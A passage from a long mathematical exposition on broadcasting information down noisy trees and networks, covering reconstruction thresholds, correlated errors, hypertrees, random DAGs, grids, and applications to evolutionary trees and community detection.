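which is close to dλ²χ when χ is small. For d = 3 and λ = 0.5, this recursion has a break-even point at χ = 1.21. Exact leaves start at infinity, since a root of 0 never produces a leaf with value 1. If the observer misreads each leaf with probability 0.26, in either direction, χ starts at 1.20 and falls to zero, and every observer's advantage goes with it. This is the mechanism behind the theorem of Janson and Mossel, in a case simple enough to calculate by hand.

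Missing leaves do not cause this problem. If the root's 1s survive, their number grows without limit, so however small the fraction of leaves the observer sees, some 1s will be visible when the tree is deep enough. A hierarchy whose only errors are omitted instructions therefore tolerates missing records at its lowest level much better than false ones.

### Messages that small families hide

Reconstruction can be possible even when λ = 0 and counting never works, as in the 16-value broadcast of Moitra and colleagues. Mossel and Peres give a simpler family of examples, and one with three values has these probabilities:

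| Parent's value | Child is 0 | Child is 1 | Child is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A grandchild is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 whatever its grandparent's value, so a single line of descent carries no information about its starting value after two steps. But a group of siblings can reveal their parent's value. If all the siblings are 0, the parent was probably 1, and if none of them is 0, it was probably 2. If some are 0 and some are not, the parent was 0. With ten children, a parent of 0 is mistaken for a 1 or a 2 only about 0.2% of the time. The observer can then use the inferred values to repeat the procedure one level up.

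Mossel and Peres also built a channel that hides the root from whole groups of grandchildren. They borrowed the idea from secret sharing, a cryptographic method for splitting a secret into pieces so that a certain number of pieces reveal it and any fewer reveal nothing. The values in their channel are polynomials. In the smallest version, the polynomials have degree at most 2 and all arithmetic is modulo 5, so there are 125 possible values.

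To produce a child, the channel picks one of the points 1, 2 and 3 at random and evaluates the parent's polynomial there. The child is a random polynomial with that value as its constant term, and nothing else about it depends on the parent. If the parent is 3 + x + 2x², its values at the three points are 1, 3 and 4 modulo 5, so the child's constant term is 1, 3 or 4.

Now suppose that each node has two children. The observer sees the root's four grandchildren and learns each child's polynomial at no more than two points. Exactly one polynomial of degree at most 2 has a given constant term and given values at two of the points. All five constant terms are therefore equally likely, so the grandchildren are independent of the children's constant terms and hence of the root.

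With three children per node, some information starts to get through. The grandchildren below one child can show the values of that child's polynomial at all three points, but the observer doesn't know which value belongs to which point. If the values are 1, 3 and 4, the six possible orders give the constant terms 3, 4, 0, 3, 2 and 4. The constant term therefore cannot be 1, and 3 and 4 are each twice as likely as 0 or 2.

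Mossel and Peres proved that such weak clues are enough to reconstruct the root at any depth if each node has enough children. For any chosen number of children per node, the same construction with polynomials of high enough degree hides the root from the grandchildren. With the degree fixed, it no longer hides the root once each node has enough children.

The proof uses a general test that merges any two values that give their children the same probabilities, treats each merged group as one value, and repeats. If all the values end up in one group, the leaves beyond a certain depth are independent of the root on every tree. If at least two groups remain, an observer can recover the root's group at any depth, with an error rate as small as desired, given enough children per node. In the polynomial example, two polynomials end up in the same group exactly when they take the same values at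 the three points, ignoring order, so the observer can learn the numbers 1, 3 and 4 but never which point each belongs to.

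## When siblings or whole levels make the same mistake

The threshold dλ² = 1 assumes that every edge errs independently, as in the model of Evans and colleagues. This assumption fails if a node sends the same copy to all its children, or if every node at a level applies the same faulty rule. It is also doubtful for AI agents, because subagents running on the same model may misread a line in the same way.

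Two simple kinds of shared error can be solved exactly. The calculations are the author's own and use only the results above. In both cases each edge still flips the bit with probability ε, so a single leaf gives as much information about the root as before, and only the relation between the errors changes.

### One bad copy for all the children

Suppose each node makes one noisy copy of its bit and gives that copy to all d children, with errors independent across nodes. Siblings then always agree, so the leaves come in groups of d identical values.

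It helps to follow the copies instead of the nodes. The root makes one copy. Each of the d children receives it and makes a copy of its own, with an independent error, and so on down. The copies therefore form an ordinary broadcast tree with independent errors. This tree starts at the root's copy and is one level shallower than the original. An observer can do no better than recover the root's copy from that tree and then guess that the root had the same value. The last step multiplies the advantage by λ, so

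advantage with shared copies at depth n = λ · Δ(n − 1),

where Δ(n − 1) is the advantage on the ordinary tree of depth n − 1. It stays positive on deep trees exactly when dλ² > 1, so the threshold does not move. But Δ is never more than 1, which means that the advantage is at most λ and the accuracy at most 1 − ε, however many children each node has.

With d = 5, ε = 0.1 and depth 3, recursive majority recovers the root 98.9% of the time if errors are independent, but 89.2% of the time if siblings all receive the same copy. Nearly all of the loss comes from the single copy the root sends to its children, which is wrong one time in ten and which nothing lower in the tree can correct.

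Siblings can also share only part of their error. Suppose that the copy for all the children is wrong with probability a, and that each child then adds an independent error with probability b. The reliability of an edge is then λ = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b). The proof of impossibility carries over, because the common copy shrinks the divergence J by (1 − 2a)² and each child's own error shrinks it by (1 − 2b)², and the product of these factors is λ² as before. Counting still works above the threshold, so the threshold depends only on the total reliability of an edge, not on how the errors divide into common and individual ones. That division does affect accuracy, which cannot exceed 1 − a.

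The variance of the leaf sum shows why the threshold stays the same when siblings share errors. Level k has dᵏ separate errors if edges err independently but only dᵏ⁻¹ if siblings err together, so every level contributes d times as much variance. For d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the top level's contribution, relative to the squared mean, rises from 0.11 to 0.56. But the contributions still add up to a finite total whenever dλ² > 1. The same is true if cousins also share errors, provided that each error is shared by at most a fixed number of nodes.

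### One flip across a whole level

An error common to an entire level is different, because the number of nodes it reaches grows with the depth. Suppose that, at each level, all the arriving copies are reversed together with probability a, in addition to any independent errors. Copying treats + and − alike, so reversing a whole level reverses everything below it and has no other effect. The leaves look exactly like those of an ordinary broadcast whose root was reversed once for each level-wide flip. Two flips cancel, so each level multiplies the advantage by 1 − 2a:

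advantage with level-wide flips at depth n = (1 − 2a)ⁿ · Δ(n).

The number of children affects only Δ(n), which cannot exceed 1. With a = 0.02 and four levels, the first factor is 0.96⁴, or 0.85, so accuracy cannot exceed about 92.5% however many leaves there are. The limit is 72% at 20 levels and 56% at 50. There is no threshold, because any a between 0 and 1/2 eventually destroys all information about the root as levels are added. A smaller a only slows the loss. The advantage halves about every 0.35/a levels, or every 17 levels for a = 0.02.

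The table compares the accuracy of recursive majority for d = 5. In all four columns, the total error rate per edge is 10%. In the fourth column, each level has a 2% chance of flipping as a whole, and independent errors of 8.3% make up the rest.

| Depth | Independent errors | Siblings share one copy | 2% level-wide, the rest independent | All errors level-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.9% | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.6% |
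| 6 | 98.9% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 63.1% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 89.1% | 82.8% | 55.4% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 89.1% | 71.8% | 50.6% |
| 50 | 98.9% | 89.1% | 56.4% | 50.0% |

In a tree with fewer than six levels, it is worse for siblings to share all their errors than for a whole level to share a fifth of them. With six or more levels, the errors shared across a level are worse.

Better aggregation cannot correct level-wide flips, because the leaves carry no information about how many occurred. The observer can correct them if the root sends a known reference bit along with the unknown one and each level-wide flip reverses both. If the reference bit arrives reversed, the observer reverses the other bit too. This works only for errors that affect both bits in the same way.

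### Teams that fail together

Siblings that sometimes fail as a group, and fail differently from one another when they do, need a richer model. Gu and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Weak Recovery Threshold for the Hypergraph Stochastic Block Model*, introduced one called broadcasting on hypertrees. Each node leads several teams of children. With probability λ a whole team copies its leader's bit exactly. Otherwise each member takes the result of its own fair coin toss. Different teams behave independently. (The papers call a leader together with one team a hyperedge and write r for its size, so a team has r − 1 members. They also write d for the number of teams, while d here remains the number of children.)

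A single child matches its leader with probability (1 + λ)/2, so λ is the edge reliability as before, but errors within a team are correlated. At λ = 0.8, a child is wrong 10% of the time, yet if one team member is wrong, each of the others is wrong with probability one half.

Suppose a leader has ten children in two teams of five, and each child is wrong 10% of the time. An observer who reads all ten recovers the leader's bit 99.9% of the time if the errors are independent, and 90% of the time if each team shares a single copy. In the hypertree model the figure is 97.5%. This is better than with a shared copy because the members of a failed team usually disagree with each other, and the observer can then ignore that team.

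λ can also be slightly negative, which makes a team less likely than chance to agree unanimously with its leader. For teams of two the lowest possible value is −1/3, where the two members never both match the leader and the other three patterns are equally likely.

Counting the leaves works for teams of any size whenever dλ² > 1. Gu and Pandey (2024) call this folklore in *Community detection in the hypergraph stochastic block model and reconstruction on hypertrees*. It is harder to determine whether an observer can succeed below that threshold.

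### Why large teams can beat the threshold

For independent errors, the information in all the leaves together is at most the sum of what each leaf holds alone. Inside a team this can fail. Let p again be the observer's probability that the leader's bit is +1, and measure information by the average of (2p − 1)², which is 0 for ignorance and 1 for certainty. An observer who sees i members of one team exactly has, by a formula in Gu's paper, information

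λ² / (λ + 2¹⁻ⁱ(1 − λ)).

One member gives λ². Two members give 2λ²/(1 + λ), which is less than 2λ² for positive λ because they partly repeat each other. Three members give 4λ²/(1 + 3λ), which is more than 3λ² when 0 < λ < 1/9. With λ = 0.05, a team of ten gives 0.048, almost twice the 0.025 from ten separate children. Ten coin tosses all agree only once in 512 tries, so a unanimous team has very probably copied its leader. Unanimity favours the value shown by 55 to 1, although each member alone is right only 52.5% of the time. Agreement between siblings is evidence here for the same reason as in messages with many possible values, which is that it rarely happens by chance.

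But teams under the same leader repeat some of each other's evidence, so their combined information is less than the sum of what each provides alone. Whether an observer can succeed below dλ² = 1 depends on whether this loss outweighs the gain, which depends on team size.

Gu and Polyanskiy proved that the threshold is exact for teams of two or three when λ is positive. They used the same symmetrised divergence J as the short proof for independent errors, and showed that a team passes on at most λ² times the sum of its members' J. For larger teams they used the average of (2p − 1)² instead, and found that the threshold is exact for every team size if λ is at least 1/5. At the threshold, λ equals 1/√d, so for positive λ this settles every tree with up to 25 children per node.

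They also proved that the threshold is not exact for teams of six or more. If each node leads enough such teams, the leaves still reveal the root at some positive values of λ with dλ² < 1. Gu and Pandey later gave a formula for where recovery starts as the number of teams grows. By the author's own numerical evaluation of that formula, the critical dλ² is about 0.78 for teams of six and about 0.11 for teams of ten. For teams of ten, counting the leaves would therefore need roughly nine times as many children as the best method. They also showed that dλ² = 1 is exact for teams of up to five once the number of teams is large.

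### The exact results of 2026

Earlier results left open trees with a moderate number of teams, and most negative values of λ. Gu settled many of these cases for trees in which the number of teams per node follows a Poisson distribution. The table combines his results with the earlier ones. "Fails" means that recovery is possible for some dλ² below 1.

| Members per team | λ positive | λ negative |
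|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | Exact | Exact |
| 4 | Exact | Exact down to −1/18; fails at the lower limit, −1/15 |
| 5 | Exact for λ ≥ 1/46 and for λ close to 0 | Exact close to 0; fails at the lower limit, −1/31 |
| 6 or more | Exact for λ ≥ 1/5; fails for small λ | Fails |

For teams of two the proof is short. Let x be the average of (2p − 1)² for a child, given the leaves below it. At dλ² = 1, the corresponding value for the parent is at most

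1 − exp(−x − x²/2),

with the worst case at λ = −1/3. Since −ln(1 − x) equals x + x²/2 + x³/3 and so on, this bound is smaller than x whenever x is positive. The information therefore shrinks at every level, and its only possible limit is zero.

For teams of three or four with sufficiently negative λ, the same kind of bound guarantees that x shrinks only once x is already small, for example below 0.2. Gu used a computer program to show that x gets that small. The program follows the information upward from exactly known leaves and rounds every intermediate result in the observer's favour, so its output is a guaranteed upper bound. For teams of three at λ = −1/7, the most negative value allowed, the bound fell to 0.2 or less within 47 levels. In each run, the average number of teams per node was at least one more than the threshold allows. A result for one pair of values also covers every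 smaller number of teams and every λ of the same sign closer to zero, so a finite list of runs was enough for a whole interval of λ.

For teams of five, the case of λ between 0 and 1/46 is not fully settled. Gu expects that for each team size there is one value of λ above which the threshold is exact and below which it fails. If so, the threshold is exact for teams of five at every positive λ, but nobody has proved that such a value exists. The proofs also require the number of teams to be random. With exactly five teams of two and λ = −1/√10, which lies on the threshold, his bound grows when x is small, although Gu and Pandey had already shown that small amounts of information decay to zero there.

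For teams of any size, if the observer sees the leaves through strong enough noise, all information about the root disappears when dλ² ≤ 1. How much noise is enough depends only on team size. Large teams can therefore preserve information about the root at or below the threshold only if the observer reads the lowest level fairly accurately, because misreading a few members is enough to hide that a team was unanimous.

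Results for negative λ also apply to a colouring problem. Take n points and a random collection of m triples of them, and colour each point red or blue so that no triple has a single colour. A random colouring satisfies any given triple with probability 3/4, so the average number of valid colourings is 2ⁿ · (3/4)ᵐ. Gu's theorem implies that, for a typical collection, the number of valid colourings grows at the same exponential rate as this average up to 1.5 triples per point, but not beyond. At this density, dλ² = 1 for teams of two with λ = −1/3. Physicists predicted this threshold in 2019.

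## Letting nodes hear from several parents

A node in a tree receives one copy of the message and has nothing to compare it with. If the copy is wrong, the node passes the error on to all its descendants, and only the observer at the bottom can try to average it away. Trees therefore need many nodes. If the levels grow more slowly than exponentially, the branching number is 1, and the leaves of a deep tree lose the root's bit at any positive flip probability.

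A node that reads several parents can correct errors on the way down. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, worked out how much this helps. A directed acyclic graph is a network of one-way links without loops. In their model the nodes form levels, and a single source at level 0 holds the result of a fair coin toss. Every later node picks m parents at random from the level above, possibly the same one twice, and receives each parent's bit through an edge that flips it with probability ε. It then combines the m copies into one bit by a fixed rule, without error, and its children read that bit. The observer sees the bits of all Lₙ nodes at level n.

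### Majority of three

Take m = 3 and let each node adopt the majority of its three copies. Call a node right if its bit equals the source's, and let u be the share of right nodes at a level minus the share of wrong ones. Each copy has bias λu, and a majority of three such copies follows the same formula as recursive majority on the way up. The expected bias of the next level is therefore

u′ = (3λu − λ³u³)/2.

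On the way up, u described the reliability of a single verdict. Here it describes the state of a whole level.

As before, the bias decays to zero if ε ≥ 1/6. If ε < 1/6, it can settle at either of two stable values,

u = ±√((3λ − 2)/λ³),

while u = 0, where half the nodes are right, is unstable because each level multiplies a small bias by 1.5λ. Near a stable value, each level multiplies a small departure by 6ε, so a network that starts with most nodes right stays near the positive one.

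The value 1/6 goes back to John von Neumann's 1956 work on computing with unreliable parts. He passed many perfect copies of a bit through noisy majority gates. His argument for 1/6 was heuristic, and his proof that reliable computation is possible covered only error rates below 0.0073.

### How wide the levels must be

The recursion gives only the expected share of correct nodes at each level. By chance, a level can contain many more wrong nodes than expected, and in a narrow network this can make the majority permanently wrong. Makur and colleagues control this risk with Hoeffding's inequality. At a level of L nodes, the share of correct nodes falls short of its expected value by γ or more with probability at most exp(−2Lγ²).

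We set a floor for the share of right nodes, somewhere between one half and the stable value. From the floor, the recursion raises the expected share by some amount γ, so the next level drops below the floor only if its share falls more than γ short of the expected value. If Lₙ is at least ln n/γ², a drop at level n has probability at most 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum, so a large enough K makes the chance of any drop after level K as small as desired. This gives the first half of their theorem for three parents. If ε < 1/6 and Lₙ ≥ C · ln n at all deep enough levels, then a majority count of level n, or even a single node's bit, beats guessing at every depth.

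The floor that maximizes γ gives C = 108 · (λ/(3λ − 2))³, which grows quickly near the threshold.

| Flip probability ε | Share of right nodes at the stable point | Width that the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.0% | 230 · ln n |
| 0.10 | 94.2% | 864 · ln n |
| 0.15 | 77.0% | 37,000 · ln n |
| 0.16 | 67.8% | 531,000 · ln n |

For ε > 1/6, majority fails even if the observer knows the wiring, provided the levels grow slowly enough. The proof compares two runs of the network with the same wiring and noise, one from each source value. Each edge either copies its input, with probability λ, or delivers a coin toss that both runs share. The expected share of nodes that differ between the runs is multiplied by at most 1.5λ at each level, and 1.5λ is below 1 in this range. If Lₙ, the number of nodes at level n, grows slowly enough that Lₙ · (1.5λ)ⁿ goes to zero, then the probability that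 the runs differ anywhere on level n also goes to zero, and in the limit the level carries no information about the source. At ε = 0.2, this covers all networks whose levels grow by less than about 11% per step.

The theorem holds for any m ≥ 3, with a critical flip probability of

1/2 − 2ᵐ⁻² / (⌈m/2⌉ · C(m, ⌈m/2⌉)),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of m items and ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. For odd m, this is the limit of recursive majority with m children per node. A fourth parent adds nothing, because a coin toss has to break the ties. The value approaches 1/2 as m grows, so with enough parents per node, logarithmic levels can carry the bit at any noise level short of total.

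### Two parents, and other rules

With two parents, a majority vote often ties. If every node instead reports 1 only when both copies are 1 (the AND rule), the levels approach the same mixture of 0s and 1s whatever the source was. Makur and colleagues alternate this rule with OR, which reports 1 when at least one copy is 1. At ε = 0.05, about 84% of the nodes at a deep AND level are 1 if the source was 1, and about 4% if it was 0. The two cases remain distinguishable for ε below (3 − √7)/4, or 0.0886, again provided that the level sizes grow at least as fast as a constant times ln n.

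Could a cleverer rule tolerate more noise? One limit comes from the bound that William Evans and Leonard Schulman proved for unreliable circuits. Whatever rules the nodes use, level n holds at most

Lₙ · (mλ²)ⁿ bits

of information about the source. If mλ² < 1 and the levels grow more slowly than exponentially, the bit is lost. This is the Kesten–Stigum condition with the number of parents in place of the number of children, and it gives 0.211 for three parents and 0.146 for two.

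For three parents, this leaves a gap between 0.167, where majority stops working, and 0.211. Makur and colleagues conjecture that no rule works in the gap if the levels grow only logarithmically. They proved a weaker statement for any odd number of parents. If the levels keep widening, but not too fast, then at or above majority's critical value no choice of rules lets an observer recover the source from one node. The proof doesn't cover an observer who reads the whole level.

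### Levels that are too narrow forget

Some growth in width is unavoidable. An edge delivers an unrelated coin toss with probability 2ε, and level n has mLₙ incoming edges. If all of them deliver coin tosses at once, that level and everything below it are independent of the source. This happens with probability (2ε) to the power mLₙ, which is at least 1/n if

Lₙ ≤ ln n / (m · ln(1/(2ε))).

The accidents at different levels are independent and the sum of 1/n over all levels is infinite, so one will eventually happen whatever combining rule the nodes use. Logarithmic growth in width is therefore the right order, although the constants are far apart. For three parents and ε = 0.1, the bit is lost if the levels are narrower than 0.21 · ln n, while the proof above requires a width of 864 · ln n.

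The critical width also depends on the number of parents. Makur and colleagues show that if each node reads the entire level above, the critical width is of order √(ln n), because wiping out a level then takes about Lₙ² coin tosses instead of mLₙ.

Growth in width hardly matters for a network of realistic depth. A network of fixed width eventually loses the bit, but that may take an extremely large number of levels. With three parents per node, ε = 0.1 and 10,000 nodes per level, the chance that the share of nodes with the correct bit falls from above 79% at one level to below 79% at the next is less than 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

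### A tree and a network at the same noise

Suppose that ε = 0.1 and the observer should be right at least 99% of the time. This accuracy requires at least 0.92 bits of information about the root. In any tree, the leaves at depth n together hold at most 0.64ⁿ bits per leaf, so there must be at least 0.92/0.64ⁿ of them.

Suppose at least 79% of the nodes at one level of the network are right. The recursion then gives an expected share of at least 82% at the next level. By the Chernoff bound, which is sharper here than Hoeffding's inequality, the share in that next level of L nodes falls below 79% with probability at most exp(−0.00358 · L). Adding these probabilities over all levels gives a sufficient width.

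| Depth | Three-parent network: nodes per level | Nodes in total | Tree: leaves at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,200 | 55,000 | 64,000 |
| 50 | 2,400 | 120,000 | 4.5 billion |
| 100 | 2,600 | 260,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Doubling the depth from 50 to 100 adds 200 nodes to each level of the network but multiplies the tree's leaves by about five billion. At depths much below 25, these bounds don't show which needs fewer nodes. The network's figures are widths that a crude argument shows are sufficient, and much narrower levels may be enough. The tree's figures are minimums that an actual tree would exceed.

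The comparison assumes independent errors. A flip that affects a whole level at once also reverses every node's majority, so such flips limit the network's accuracy exactly as they limit a tree's, however wide the network is.

### Random wiring and explicit designs

The theorems about random wiring describe an average over all possible networks. If the bit survives on average, it must survive in at least one particular network. Suitable fixed wirings therefore exist for any ε below majority's critical value, though this argument doesn't identify one.

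Makur and colleagues also give an explicit design built from expander graphs, which are sparse networks in which any small group of nodes links to nearly as many different nodes as it has outgoing edges. So when only a small group of nodes in a level is wrong, few nodes in the next level have more than one wrong parent. The levels start at a constant width, which doubles each time the depth is squared, so the width again grows like ln n.

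The design works for every ε < 1/2, but one of its conditions requires 8/m^(1/5) to be less than 1/2, which means more than 16⁵, or about a million, parents per node at any noise level. Random wiring needs only three parents if ε < 1/6. A deterministic method builds the expanders for the first r levels in slightly more than polynomial time in r. A randomized method takes only about ln r · ln ln r steps, but it can fail. Makur and colleagues left open whether a deterministic polynomial-time method exists.

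### Regular grids

In these networks a node can read any node of the level above, whereas in a regular grid it can read only its neighbours there. In two dimensions, level n of the grid is a row of n + 1 nodes, each of which sends its bit to the two nodes below it. Nodes inside the row have two parents, and the two at the ends have one. The row is far wider than ln n, so the argument about narrow levels doesn't apply.

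Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2020) conjecture in *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids* that if all nodes use the same rule, a two-dimensional grid loses the bit at every positive noise level, whatever the rule is. They also conjecture that grids of three or more dimensions can keep the bit if the noise is low enough. The two-dimensional conjecture follows from the information bound for ε above 0.146, because such a grid has at most 2ⁿ paths from the source to level n.

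Below that value, they go through the possible rules. There are 16 ways to combine two bits into one. Two of them ignore both inputs, and four use only one, which turns the grid into a tree with branching number 1. The bit is lost at every noise level in all six cases. Symmetry reduces the other ten to four cases:

- **AND.** They proved that the bit is lost at every noise level. As in the random network, they run the grid from both source values with shared noise, and they show that the two runs eventually agree on a whole row.
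- **XOR**, which reports whether the two copies differ. They proved loss at every noise level here too. Each node's bit is a sum, modulo 2, of the source bit and the errors so far, and this turns the question into one about decoding an error-correcting code.
- **NAND**, the reverse of AND. They proved that the bit is lost if a certain kind of scoring function exists, one that counts the nodes still differing between the two runs and doesn't increase on average from row to row. A computer found such functions for each noise level they tried, from 0.0001 to 0.2, but numerical solutions are not a proof.
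- **Implication**, which reports 0 only if the first copy is 1 and the second is 0. They did not analyse this rule, though they expect the method for NAND to apply.

The NAND case shows that results for random networks don't reliably carry over to grids. A random network of NAND nodes behaves like the one that alternates AND and OR, so it keeps the bit for ε below 0.0886, but numerical evidence suggests that the NAND grid loses it at any noise level. The errors caused by a wrong node can appear anywhere in the next level of the random network, whereas they form blocks in the grid because neighbouring nodes share a parent.

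The case for the conjecture comes from cellular automata, which are rows or planes of cells that update in steps based on their neighbours' values. A two-dimensional grid is a one-dimensional automaton that starts from one cell and grows by one cell per step. In a row, a long block of wrong bits is hard to remove because a cell at its edge has neighbours with different values and no way to determine which is wrong. Researchers therefore expect simple one-dimensional automata to lose all information about their starting state under noise, a conjecture that *Gaussian Broadcast on Grids* (2024) credits to Lawrence Gray and calls very strong. The known exceptions have many more states per cell or rules that vary over space and time.

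In a plane, a block of wrong bits has corners, and a simple rule can correct the block starting at a corner. In Andrei Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Under weak noise, this rule keeps a plane of identical bits mostly intact, and Gács (2021) writes in *A new version of Toom's proof* that there are now several proofs of this stability. Makur and colleagues show that a three-dimensional grid of majority nodes is the same process as Toom's rule with noisy edges on a growing triangle of cells.

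This doesn't prove that the bit can be recovered on the three-dimensional grid. Toom's plane starts with infinitely many copies of the bit, but the grid starts with one, and the nodes along its boundary have fewer than three parents. *Linear Programs with Polynomial Coefficients and Applications to 1D Cellular Automata* (2022) still lists recovery in three or more dimensions as an open question.

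## The same threshold in evolutionary trees and community detection

So far the observer has known which node descends from which, but in two other problems the tree is hidden. Biologists try to infer from genes how living species are related, and network scientists try to sort a network's nodes into groups using only its links. The condition dλ² > 1 separates easy cases from hard ones in both problems.

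### Finding an evolutionary tree

In the simplest model of evolution, today's species are the leaves of a binary tree and their extinct ancestors are its internal nodes. Each site in the genome holds one of two values, and a mutation flips it with probability ε along each edge. A site is then one broadcast, and a sequence of k sites is k independent broadcasts down the same tree. The biologist has the sequences of n living species and wants to find the tree that connects them. No method can locate the root, because with symmetric mutations the leaf values have the same distribution wherever the root is.

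No method can work unless the sequences are long enough. About 2⁹⁵⁰⁰ different trees can join 1,000 species, and each site gives only one bit per species, so nine sites allow only 2⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, too few to produce every tree. In general, the length has to grow at least in proportion to log n for n species. Mike Steel conjectured that a length proportional to log n is also enough if every edge's mutation probability lies between some positive minimum and a maximum below (√2 − 1)/√8, or about 0.146, which is the critical flip probability for a tree with two children per node.

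The conjecture is surprising because distant species are hard to compare. Two species m edges apart have correlation λᵐ, and an average over k sites estimates this with a random error of about 1/√k. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,024 species at depth 10, species on opposite sides of the root are 20 edges apart and have correlation 0.0115. The error exceeds this correlation until k reaches about 7,500, and the required k grows like n to the power 1.29. It is much easier to tell siblings, with correlation 0.64, from first cousins, with 0.41.

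Mossel's *Phase Transitions in Phylogeny* gives a method that uses only short comparisons when the tree is balanced, meaning that all leaves are equally far from the root. The method groups the species into small subtrees a few levels high. For every site, it takes a majority vote among the species in each subtree to estimate the bit of their common ancestor. It then treats the estimated ancestral sequences as the new leaves and repeats until it reaches the root.

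This works only if the estimates do not get worse from round to round. At ε = 0.1, a majority over two levels (four descendants) multiplies a small correlation by 0.96, so the correlation slowly fades. A majority over three levels (eight descendants) multiplies it by 1.12, and the correlation settles at a positive value. A suitable number of levels exists exactly when 2λ² > 1. Each round then goes wrong with probability at most n² · exp(−ck), where c does not depend on the number of species n. A sequence length k proportional to log n is therefore enough for both deep and shallow trees, though the constant differs.

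Daskalakis, Mossel and Roch (2018), in *Evolutionary Trees and the Ising Model on the Bethe Lattice*, extended the proof to trees of any shape. An unbalanced tree has no levels to work through, so their algorithm has to decide which pieces to join next using only short comparisons. It also has to estimate different ancestors from separate sets of species, because shared errors would distort the estimated distance between them. Mutation rates may differ between edges, which can make a majority vote over all descendants no better than a random guess. Taking the majority a few levels at a time avoids this problem and does not require knowing the rates.

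Unlike Steel's conjecture, their theorem requires all edge lengths to be multiples of some fixed step Δ. The length of an edge is −½ ln λ, so that lengths add up along a path. The sequence length in the theorem grows like 1/Δ² as Δ shrinks. They had announced the result earlier without this condition, but the last step of the proof needs it.

### Why deep branches disappear

When ε is above 0.146, the required sequence length can grow as a power of n. Mossel considered a balanced binary tree chosen at random and bounded the probability that any method finds it. Up to logarithmic factors, the sequence length must grow at least as fast as n to the power 0.47 at ε = 0.2, and at least in proportion to n at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.2, this minimum length about doubles when the number of species quadruples. Majority estimates still work at this noise level if the sequences are long enough, but the length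 he could prove sufficient grows slightly faster than n to the power 1.9.

The reason is the loss of information described in earlier sections, which affects every ancestor near the top as well as the root. Suppose a biologist already knows four large groups of species, each with a single ancestor, and only needs to work out how the four ancestors pair up. The species carry evidence about the pairing only through their ancestors' bits. A group of depth 20, about a million species, holds at most (2λ²)²⁰ bits of information per site about its ancestor, which is 0.0014 bits at ε = 0.2. Choosing correctly among the three equally likely pairings takes 1.58 bits, so with four groups contributing, the biologist needs at least 280 sites. For groups of depth 30 the minimum is about 7,600, and every ten further levels multiply it by 27. If the sequences are much shorter than this, the data look almost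 the same whichever way the ancestors pair up.

These are worst cases. Mossel points out that in typical random trees every ancestor has a living descendant only a few edges away. A power of log n sites is then enough at any fixed mutation rate between 0 and ½.

DNA has four letters, not two. If all mutations between letters are equally likely, dλ² = 1 corresponds to a 22% chance that a letter changes along an edge. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that logarithmic length is enough below this value, again with discretised edge lengths. The value is also the exact threshold if the biologist reads the living species' letters through arbitrarily strong noise. Without that noise, the threshold is less certain, because nobody has settled the case of four values and two children per node.

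### Finding groups in a network

The stochastic block model is a random network with hidden groups. In the simplest version, a fair coin assigns each of n nodes to one of two groups. Each pair of nodes is linked with probability a/n if they are in the same group and b/n if they are not, so a node has d = (a + b)/2 links on average, however large the network. The observer sees only the links and has to assign the nodes to groups so that clearly more than half are right. Swapping the two group names doesn't count as an error.

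Around any node, such a network looks like a broadcast tree. The node has about d neighbours, each of them has about d further neighbours, and short loops are rare in a large network. A neighbour belongs to the same group with probability a/(a + b), so group membership passes outward like a bit with reliability λ = (a − b)/(a + b). The condition dλ² > 1 becomes

(a − b)² > 2(a + b).

With a = 5 and b = 1, the two sides are 16 and 12, and an algorithm can detect the groups. With a = 4 and b = 1, they are 9 and 10, and no method can sort the nodes better than random guessing, even though on average 80% of a node's links stay within its group.

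Decelle, Krzakala, Moore and Zdeborová conjectured this condition in 2011, and Mossel, Neeman and Sly proved that detection is impossible when it fails. Gulikers, Lelarge and Massoulié use a similar argument in *An Impossibility Result for Reconstruction in the Degree-Corrected Stochastic Block Model* (2015). The observer, who must guess the group of one node, is also told the groups of all nodes exactly R steps away. This can only help, and the network beyond those nodes then adds almost nothing. The remaining task is to guess the root of a random tree from its level R, which the tree theorem rules out as R grows. The proof also has to account for the small amount of information in absent links.

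The tree theorem does not prove that the groups can be detected above the threshold, because on a tree the observer reads the leaves, whereas in the network nobody knows the group of any node. Massoulié, and independently Mossel, Neeman and Sly, proved that they can be detected, using polynomial-time algorithms. Massoulié's algorithm extracts the groups from a matrix that counts, for each pair of nodes, the paths between them that never visit a node twice.

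Real networks have a few nodes with very many links. Gulikers and colleagues model this by giving each node a random weight and multiplying the probability of a link by the weights of both nodes. For two groups, detection is impossible if (a − b)² times the average squared weight is at most 2(a + b), and they cite a follow-up paper that proves detection is possible when it is greater. Uneven weights make detection easier because a link is more likely to lead to a node with a high weight, which has many links of its own, so the tree around a node branches faster. In the example with a = 4 and b = 1, weights that average 1 make the groups detectable if their variance exceeds 0.11, although the average number of links stays the same.

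### Groups that exist but may be too hard to find

With q equally likely groups, the tree around a node carries a message with q possible values, d = (a + (q − 1)b)/q and λ = (a − b)/(a + (q − 1)b). Efficient algorithms detect the groups whenever dλ² > 1, for every q. For three or four groups and a large enough average number of links, Mossel and colleagues proved that no method can detect them when dλ² ≤ 1, so in these cases efficient algorithms succeed whenever detection is possible.

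For five or more groups, the physicists instead conjectured that at some values of dλ² below 1, the links contain enough information to detect the groups, but no efficient algorithm can use it. The evidence for the first half is strong. On the corresponding tree, the leaves keep information about the root somewhat below the threshold for every q ≥ 5. This does not automatically carry over to the network, where no labels are visible. Mossel and colleagues cite proofs that detection is possible below the threshold for networks with at least 11 groups if λ is positive, and with at least five if λ is negative. These proofs allow the algorithm to be extremely slow. For example, trying every assignment of 100 nodes to 11 groups would mean checking more than 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities.

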